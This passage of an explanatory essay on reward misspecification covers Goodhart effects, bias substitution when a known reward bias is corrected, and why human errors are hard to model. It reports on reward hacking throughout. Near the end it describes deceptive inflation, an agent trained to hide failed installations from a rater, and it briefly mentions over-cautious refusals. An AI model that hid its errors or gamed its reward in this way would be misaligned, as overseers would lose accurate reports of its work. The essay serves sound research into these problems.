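| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

The proxy with rare errors looks far better in an audit. Its average absolute error is 0.02, compared with 0.8 for the proxy with normal errors, and it also does better under mild selection. But a true reward of 6 is so unlikely that nearly every answer that scores 6 on this proxy does so because of a large error. With normal errors, a high score most likely comes from a moderately large error combined with a moderately high true reward, so stronger selection keeps increasing both.

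A KL penalty doesn't remove the danger from heavy tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The policy only has to give extreme answers occasionally. In the example, the starting model produces an error above 1,000 once in 100 million answers. A policy that did so 1% of the time would raise the average score by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.13. A policy that produced errors above a million once in 100,000 answers would also add at least 10 points, at a divergence of only about 0.0002. Since the error is independent of the true reward, the average true reward does not change.

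The theorem shows that such policies exist, but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. The reward models they examined seem to be light-tailed. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

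The reassuring result also requires the error to be independent of the true reward, and the people who proved it doubt that this holds in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that ambitious plans are likely both to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. If the error is not independent, selecting by the proxy can do worse on average than choosing at random, even if the evaluator is right on average; independence rules this out. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score eventually fell, which shows that at least one of the favourable conditions can fail in ordinary reward models.

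Selecting less strongly for high scores also helps against errors that nobody has described. Everitt and colleagues recommend quantilisation for this purpose: choosing at random among options that score well enough, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If 100 states have high observed rewards and at most five of them are corrupt, a random choice picks a corrupt state at most 5% of the time, whereas an agent that always takes the highest score may pick one every time.

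The size of the risk in the third premise therefore depends on the tail of the error's distribution, the error's relationship to the true reward and how hard the system optimises. A designer who cannot describe the error will seldom know the first two.

### When a corrected proxy does worse

In this version of the running example, answers A and B are unchanged, but a much worse answer replaces the earlier answer C. The new answer has a quality of 3 and is 200 words long, but it sounds very certain, and the reward model gives it 5.5 points for that. The designer knows about the length bonus but has never noticed the bonus for certainty.

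| | Quality (true reward) | Length bonus | Certainty bonus | Score | Score after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Answer B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Answer C | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 |

B has the highest original score, but C has the highest corrected score. Exactly correcting a real bias therefore reduces the quality of the chosen answer from 6 to 3, because the length bonus happened to keep a worse answer out of first place.

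The correction cut the average error, the usual measure of success, from 4.8 points to 1.8. But it left the greatest difference between any two errors at 5.5, and this difference limits the possible loss. Gentler optimisation reduces the damage but does not remove it. If the starting model writes the three answers equally often and training uses a KL penalty with β = 1, average quality is about 5.5 when training on the original score and 4.9 when training on the corrected one.

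However, the example depends on carefully chosen numbers. If the certainty bonus were below 5 points, the corrected score would select A, raising quality from 6 to 8. If the bonus were above 6 points, both scores would select C, and the correction would make no difference. The correction does harm only when the bonus is between 5 and 6 points. With other answers, this range could be wider or narrower, and estimating how likely the harm is requires knowing something about the hidden bonus.

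Error-rate inversion can fail in a similar way. The earlier checker was assumed to pass 10% of wrong answers and reject 30% of correct ones, but the policy might learn to produce a kind of wrong answer that passes 80% of the time.

| | Average verdict | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.7 | (0.7 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.00 |
| New kind of wrong answer | 0.8 | (0.8 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.17 |

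The correction assumes that wrong answers average 0, but these wrong answers average more than correct ones. The checker already favoured them by 0.1 points, and the division widens the gap to 0.17. Unlike the length correction, this one doesn't change which answer scores higher. It has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. If the policy starts with equal shares of both kinds of answer and β is 0.05, the wrong kind ends up with 88% under the original verdicts and 97% under the corrected ones.

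Measuring the error rates again may not solve the problem. Suppose the designer finds that wrong answers now pass 80% of the time and puts that figure into the formula. The divisor becomes 1 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.1, so an accepted answer earns −2 and a rejected one earns 8. This works on the new sample, where correct answers again average 1 and wrong ones average 0. But a blank page, which the checker always rejects, now earns 8 points. The new rates are accurate for the current policy, but using them gives the next policy a much easier exploit. A designer who keeps measuring would catch the blank pages too, but might by then prefer to repair the checker.

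The argument shows only that correction is not guaranteed to work when errors are unknown. Correction will often help, particularly when the hidden errors are small, when optimisation is mild or when good labels continue to be collected as the policy changes. But a designer who does not know what errors remain cannot establish in advance that it will help in their case.

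## What happens in experiments when one known bias is removed

In the invented case of answer C, an exact length correction let a hidden bonus for certainty decide which answer won. Lamparth and colleagues report a similar effect in real training, where removing one bias from a reward moves the optimisation pressure onto another. They call this reward bias substitution.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

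The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Each answer earned its score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, minus a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (tokens / 100).

With λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers did four 600-step training runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the models had to answer in their own words and state how likely each answer was to be right.

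| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

At λ = 8, the models were 84% confident in their answers to the trivia questions, but only 41% of those answers were correct. Their confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones (in the last row, 50% is chance). Training without the penalty barely changed these measures, so the damage came from the penalty and not from reinforcement learning in general. A designer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

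Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the models dropped hedges such as "I'm not certain", which use up tokens and tend to get lower scores from reward models anyway. They did not directly test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the change. Accuracy also fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4. Since a model can sound more confident without becoming less accurate, the penalty may have reduced accuracy by some other route. The label "substitution" depends on the rise in confidence, which was the smaller change.

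The experiment is also an imperfect test of removing a known bias, because the researchers chose the penalty by hand rather than estimating it from the reward model. Without a penalty, answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, although a 256-token limit during training may have restricted this growth. There was little sign of a length bias large enough to justify subtracting 8 points per 100 tokens. The results come from one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

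Some support comes from a different research group. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three larger language models, using another reward model. The penalised models still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not measure whether the penalty had made refusals more common.

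### Why changing one feature moves another

The least-squares correction can fit several features at once. If Φ is a list of features such as length, confidence and flattery, their coefficients over the audit distribution are

g = (average of ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of Φ × proxy).

After the designer subtracts the length term, repeating the fit on the same answers gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The algebra guarantees this result, so it can't be used to tell how training on the corrected reward affects a policy.

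In a simple case one can calculate what happens to the policy. Suppose the features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed, and the proxy adds c points for each unit of length and fixed amounts for the other features. Training under a KL penalty of strength β has an exact solution here. Removing the length term changes the trained policy's average for any other feature k by

−c × covariance(length, k) / β,

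where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. If that model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, correcting for length makes the trained policy more confident, although nobody has changed the reward for confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. When the researchers asked the same models for a plain verdict, they found no reliable link between taking the person's side and length.

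The formula suggests that penalising length could increase flattery, but the training experiment did not show this. When a user questioned the model's correct answers, it switched to wrong ones 65% of the time before training, and 58%, 65% and 60% after training with the three length penalties. However, giving way on facts differs from taking someone's side in a quarrel, and the starting rate was already so high that it had little room to rise.

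### Outcomes that a benchmark cannot tell apart

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies trained with the original and the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward or any other spurious feature has changed. A spurious feature is one on their list that the true reward does not depend on. An example with three features (length, confidence and accuracy) produces the four main outcomes. The true reward is accuracy, the proxy is the sum of all three features, each feature has variance 1, and β = 1. The designer removes length from the proxy.

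| Covariance of length with accuracy | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in true reward | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Bias substitution also includes cases where another spurious feature changes but the true reward does not. If neither changes, the correction is a "silent non-op". The definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even a welcome one, so a length correction that also made a policy less overconfident would count as contaminated.

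If the designer checks the correction on a fixed benchmark, every score they can calculate from it is the same in all four rows, because the reward model, the correction and the benchmark answers are the same and only the starting model differs. This holds even if someone supplies the true reward of every benchmark answer. The paper's first theorem uses a construction of this kind to show that no score based only on an audit distribution can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, however many questions the benchmark has or features it measures.

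The construction works because the benchmark answers, as is usual, don't come from the starting model. A designer who audited the starting model's own answers could measure the two covariances and, in this example, predict the outcome. In more complex cases, the prediction would become less reliable the more strongly the model was optimised.

Benchmarks still have some value despite the theorem. Since Gao and colleagues' experiments in 2022, other researchers have tested how well benchmark scores predict the result of optimisation. Wen and colleagues (2025), as described by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a common benchmark, had a rank correlation with the policies' results of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Benchmarks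 can also miss improvements. Shen and colleagues (2023) made a change to a reward model that shifted its accuracy on preference tests by at most one point, but in a single run human raters found the resulting policy more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%.

The second theorem shows that a designer can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the true reward and every listed spurious feature in the answers of both policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. They are hard to obtain, however, because the designer needs a trustworthy measure of true reward and a complete list of features. In the answer C example, a designer whose list left out certainty would see quality fall and no other listed feature change, and would call the result overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say that such a test can rule out substitution only among the measured features.

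They recommend testing each correction with best-of-n selection or a short training run, using at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user). If true reward falls, the designer can try subtracting only a fraction of the estimated bias. If some fraction improves true reward, the full correction was too large. If no fraction helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and shrinking the correction will not recover it.

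### Removing a direction from a reward model

A designer can intervene inside the reward model instead of subtracting a word count. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five existing reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Lamparth, Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer also worked on the bias substitution paper, so the two papers are not independent.

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and calculates the score from the last such list. To find a direction for verbosity, the researchers collect the activations for verbose and concise answers to the same questions. They subtract the concise average from the verbose average and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. For an answer with activations h, the correction is

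h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α is the strength of the removal, normally 1. If the final score is a weighted sum w · h, this is the same as subtracting

α(p · h)(w · p)

from the score. The method is therefore another form of feature subtraction, with p · h as the feature and w · p as its coefficient. The advantage is that p · h reflects how the reward model itself represents verbosity. A designer need not know, for instance, that a length bonus stops at 1,000 words.

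The length test used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem, a language model wrote a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer of about 477 words. The researchers then measured how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after removal | Verbose correct answer, before → after removal |
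|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the classic bias toward long answers. It could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of equal length, and its 84% accuracy when the correct answer was verbose came from favoring length. After the correction, that accuracy fell to near chance, as it should have. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often preferred a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

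The newer models do not penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, their scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers there may be better, but a correction with a single coefficient fitted on RewardBench2 would subtract points for length and worsen the existing penalty on length in the mathematics problems.

Removing a direction also greatly reduced the reward models' bias against expressions of uncertainty. Before the removal, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer made the models choose it over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average. Afterward, the change for individual models ranged from a 1.8-point decrease to a 3.6-point increase. The effect of the correction on Skywork-Llama-8B depended on whether the model could answer the question. On MMLU questions it could answer correctly,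 it scored the direct version of the correct answer higher than the hedged one 65% of the time, compared with 34% on questions it got wrong. Before the correction, both figures were about 99%.

Skywork-Llama-8B is also the reward model from the length-penalty experiment, so a large bonus for sounding certain was available to the policy throughout. In the runs without a length penalty, the policy did not exploit this bonus, at least within 600 steps. This fits the suggestion that the penalty added an incentive to drop hedges.

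In a related test, the researchers used each reward model to select a label of low, medium or high confidence for an answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the selected label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half as much left it at 0.35. In this second model, the method also removed some useful information about which answers were right.

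Results for position bias, a preference for options in certain places on a list, were also mixed. The researchers moved the correct option among four positions in multiple-choice mathematics questions. The correction reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across those positions from 27.7 percentage points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

None of these corrections reduced general accuracy much. Removing the length direction lowered the average score on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the statistical test ruled out a drop of five points or more. Five points is a wide margin, and RewardBench2 is a fixed benchmark of the kind the first theorem covers.

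### Sycophancy and writing style

Removing a direction did not work for sycophancy. The researchers added a suggested answer to each question and compared responses that agreed with the user to responses that did not. In one test, on questions Skywork-Qwen-8B would otherwise get right, the removal cut the rate at which it accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it would otherwise get wrong, the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, both rates got worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B, with acceptance of wrong suggestions rising from 75.6% to 88.7% and acceptance of correct ones falling from 96.3% to 27.6%.

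The direction represents agreement with the user, which is desirable when the user is right. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, using only the activations. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1 on length. After they removed the direction used by the length classifier for AllenAI-Llama-8B, its score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, which suggests that nearly all of this model's information about length lies in one direction.

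The paper also classes a preference for particular writing styles as resistant. To measure it, the researchers calculated how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Across all ten language models, the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1. Some of the correlation may reflect quality, since text that is more probable under a capable model may be better.

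Fein and colleagues argue that a single linear correction cannot fix this preference because style is entangled with content. Their classifier results support this argument less clearly for style than for sycophancy. The style classifier's score fell from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62 after one direction was removed, much as it did for length. Removing a style signal from the activations would not necessarily improve the reward, but these figures do not show that the signal is spread over many directions.

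### Published length corrections under selection

Both papers report a test of two length corrections under best-of-64 selection. One removes a direction. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al., 2025), subtracts the estimated average score of answers of about the same length from each answer's score. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the second method cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. The researchers calculated these figures by pooling answers to all the prompts.

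Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so it can favor shorter or longer answers even when length and score are uncorrelated across the pooled data. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with scores of 5 and 3, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words with scores of 6 and 4. The pooled correlation is exactly zero, but the shorter answer scores two points higher on each prompt, so selection picks it both times.

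The next table shows the average correlation between length and reward within each prompt. The win rate is how often AlpacaEval's automatic judge preferred answers chosen with the corrected reward to those chosen with the original, after adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, Huang's method | Win rate, Huang's method | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, direction removed |
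|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | +0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.041 | 51.8% |

Huang's method left all four newer reward models favouring shorter answers, and three of them depended on length more than before. Removing a direction brought the correlation between reward and length closer to zero for all five models and improved the answers for four. But with AllenAI-Llama-8B, it almost eliminated the correlation and produced the worst win rate in the table. Evidently, making the reward less dependent on length does not always improve the chosen answers.

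On held-out GSM8K problems, direction removal raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. Direction removal changed no other model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points, while Huang's method lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The comparison suits the researchers' own method better than Huang and colleagues' method. The researchers built their length direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt, while Huang and colleagues designed their method to remove the pooled correlation. The test also used only selection, without training a policy. Nobody tracked features other than length, so the failures could be either substitution or overcorrection.

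### Evidence that corrections help

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and concluded that none reports enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, either in the original results or when the team repeated the tests. Another 12 measured the policy's answers and reported an improvement, but did not report changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the policy's true reward changed. None of the 30 measured a policy's confidence after a length correction.

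The standard is strict, since the five works with a failure include one in which removing a length direction improved the selected answers for four of five reward models. The twelve that reported improvements may include cases in which another bias replaced the one removed. A designer may still reasonably accept a somewhat more confident policy if its answers are better overall, but whether they are better depends on how the researchers measured quality. A judge that favours confident answers would count the new bias as an improvement, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend a judge that does not share the standards of the reward being optimised.

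The strongest contrary claim comes from a separate group, at Alibaba and two research institutions in Shenzhen. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, correct the reward model during its own training. Their aim is to maximise

I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ × I(preference; bias),

where "preference" is the reward model's prediction of which answer people prefer. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, so it also registers relationships that a straight line misses. If a reward peaks at 500 words and falls off equally on both sides, for example, its correlation with length can be zero although length clearly affects it.

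Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large model, so the method uses bounds. The usual preference training loss handles the first term. For the second, an additional network learns to predict the bias, such as which of two answers is longer, from the reward model's activations. The reward model learns to rank the answers correctly while making that prediction harder. It calculates its scores from the activations, so the scores cannot contain more information about length than the activations do.

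Li and colleagues applied the method to length, sycophancy and formatting. They report that it reduced each bias, and that policies trained with the corrected rewards did better than those from earlier methods on tests including mathematics, general knowledge and conversation. If those gains hold up, correcting a named bias does not have to make a policy worse. The sycophancy result also suggests that the failure to remove sycophancy from finished reward models may be due more to the linear method than to sycophancy itself.

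When longer answers really are better, the method loses some information about quality by removing all information about length. The weight λ sets the balance between removing length information and keeping quality information. The designer must also choose the biases in advance and label them in the training data. The bounds apply only to the pairs of answers in those data.

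## Whether human error can be modelled and subtracted

In all of those experiments, someone had already decided that length or flattery was a fault and not something people wanted. Human mistakes follow patterns. If raters err as predictably as Yudkowsky claims in item 20 of his list, a system with enough data might learn those patterns and subtract the errors without anyone having to name each bias.

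A system can predict what people will do without knowing which part of their behaviour is a mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. But a system that assumes people overvalue short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

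### Why doing better than people requires a model of their mistakes

Paul Christiano set out the problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), which discusses inverse reinforcement learning, a method that uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward they are pursuing. To isolate the difficulty, he imagines a designer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano thinks it remains wide open.

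A system that perfectly copies the table of the person's choices will perform exactly as well as the person. To do better, it has to depart from the table where the person made mistakes. That requires a model of the mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair." Engineers can't improve this model in the usual way, by checking its predictions against data, because two models can predict the same choices but classify different ones as mistakes.

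Researchers usually assume that people choose the best option apart from random slips. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he suspects it is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI system to pursue on their behalf. He doubts that a model of human imperfections would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

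He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He doesn't expect the same to be true of designing a city or running a company.

The argument applies most directly to systems that learn by watching people act. Raters can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so a system trained on ratings can somewhat outperform its raters without any model of their mistakes. But if some of the ratings are wrong, the designer again has to decide which to disregard.

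### One choice with three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a person's behaviour alone does not determine what they want. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

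Less artificial planners lead to the same problem. Suppose a rater compares answer A (quality 8, 200 words) with answer B (quality 6, 500 words) and picks B. Over many comparisons, the rater always picks the answer with the higher total of quality plus 0.01 points per word. This rater could be

- a rational person who wants both quality and length;
- a perfectly anti-rational person, who wants that total to be as low as possible but always picks the option they like least;
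- a person who wants only quality, but mistakes each extra word for 0.01 points of it.

To see why the difference matters, add an answer D with a quality of 1 and a length of 50 words.

| | Rational | Anti-rational | Biased towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of A | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| True reward of B | 11 | −11 | 6 |
| True reward of D | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Rater's choice between A and B | B | B | B |
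| Answer with the highest true reward | B | D | A |

A system meant to serve this rater should write B, D or A, depending on which explanation is right. More comparisons won't show which one is right, because all three predict the same choice between any two answers the rater could see.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward together. In the example, the rational and biased explanations differ only in whether the length bonus is in the reward or the planner. The anti-rational explanation is the rational one with two minus signs added, so all three have programs of nearly the same length.

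The general argument starts from the fact that any planner and reward that fit a person must together contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. In the first, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In the second, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and maximises it. In the third, the person gets a reward of -1 for doing whatever they do, and minimises it.

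Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the theorem to programming languages that can express these few extra steps briefly, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. Their evidence includes anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on people's judgements. A full account of anchoring would have to state how strong the effect is in every case, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

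Even if this claim is wrong, simplicity can't rule out the opposite of the truth. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward turns any explanation, including the correct one, into an opposite explanation of almost the same length. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. One such assumption is that people usually do what gets them what they want. This rules out the anti-rational rater but not the other two, and if anything it favours the rational rater, who never makes a mistake, over the one with a length bias.

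Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She bets. She may want the money and have calculated that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has them. If a computer program made Alice's decisions, an observer could tell from its code whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know what the variables in the code stand for, and nobody knows the equivalent for the human brain.

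### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues tested whether a few weak assumptions are enough to learn people's biases from data. They simulated people moving around grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged the risk of slipping, or had trouble with temptations along the way. Including a noisy version of each, there were 12 types of planner. A neural network learned how a simulated person planned, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that made the network reproduce that person's moves.

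The method assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the mirror image, so Shah and colleagues tried two additional assumptions. In one version, they knew the true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, they knew none of the rewards but assumed that people are close to rational, so they first trained the network to imitate perfect planners. They then measured how much of the maximum true reward a system would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

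| Method | Average over all 12 | Overconfident person | Rational but noisy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.5% | 8.5% |
| Assume random slips | 79.7% | 70.7% | 90.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Learn the planner, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| Learn the planner from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
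| Assume near-perfect planning, with an exact calculation | 71.9% | 97.5% | 8.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. However, the method in the last row replaces the neural network with an exact planning calculation and makes no allowance for bias, and it did better than learning for every simulated person without noise, including the biased ones. The network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and Shah and colleagues concluded that methods that learn the bias would need better neural planners to be practical.

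Learning from scratch produced nearly worthless rewards but predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls and asked what a perfect planner would do next, the network trained from scratch was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the one that began with perfect planning. Christiano, like Armstrong and Mindermann, describes this problem, in which a model can predict people well and still be wrong about what they want.

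All the people in these experiments were simulated, and they used the same planner in every grid. Shah and colleagues consider that a strong assumption for real people, who may have different biases in different tasks.

### How wrong a model of people can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an incorrect model of people still leads to an acceptable reward. Let f be the designer's model of how behaviour follows from a reward, and let g be how it really follows. With unlimited data, the designer infers a reward R′ that satisfies

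f(R′) = g(R),

where R is the true reward. One standard for success is that R′ and R rank all policies in the same order. Suppose f would meet this standard if it were correct. Then a wrong f also meets it exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)),

where t is some change to the reward that never affects the ranking of policies. In other words, real people must behave as the model predicts for people with an equivalent reward.

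If raters are more careless than the designer assumes, they may respond to a two-point gap as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a one-point gap. Then g(R) = f(R/2), and the designer infers a reward that is half the true size but ranks everything correctly, so the mistake can do little harm. If the designer instead leaves out a systematic preference for length, g(R) = f(R + 0.01 × words), and the inferred reward includes a length bonus. Even a small bonus can change the ranking and reverse a choice.

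This test is all-or-nothing. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate went on to study how far the inferred reward can differ from the true one, for example when the model of human behaviour has the wrong parameters. They do not expect any such model to be completely accurate.

If a designer knows a person's bias, it can make that person's preferences easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, describes a person near a hole with two rewards in reach. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward they preferred, so an observer couldn't tell which one it was. An optimist would take the risk and go for the preferred reward, and an observer who knew about the optimism could then identify it.

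### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some rating errors come from missing information, not poor judgement. Leon Lang and colleagues analyse these in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using software agents whose raters see only a log of the work. Training then rewards a policy for how good its work appears. For any policy,

apparent reward = true reward + average overestimate − average underestimate.

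If training finds a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, then either the overestimate has increased or the underestimate has shrunk. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the log depends only on what happened, and the policies that look best are not actually the best, at least one of the two must occur.

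An example with invented numbers shows deceptive inflation. An agent tries to install software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and one that the agent hides by suppressing the error message is worth −6. Making no attempt is worth 0 and leaves the log empty, as a hidden failure does. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, the rater will value it at −1.2.

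| | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt and show errors | (6 − 4)/2 = 1 | 1 |
| Attempt and hide errors | (6 − 6)/2 = 0 | (6 − 1.2)/2 = 2.4 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. If the rater suspected a hidden failure 80% of the time, the rater would value an empty log at −4.8, hiding errors would average only 0.6, and the honest policy would score higher. In the paper's simulation of a similar task, the learned behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

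Too much suspicion causes overjustification. In the paper's second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to produce long logs to prove otherwise. The rater is better informed but worse off overall, because they would prefer not to read the logs.

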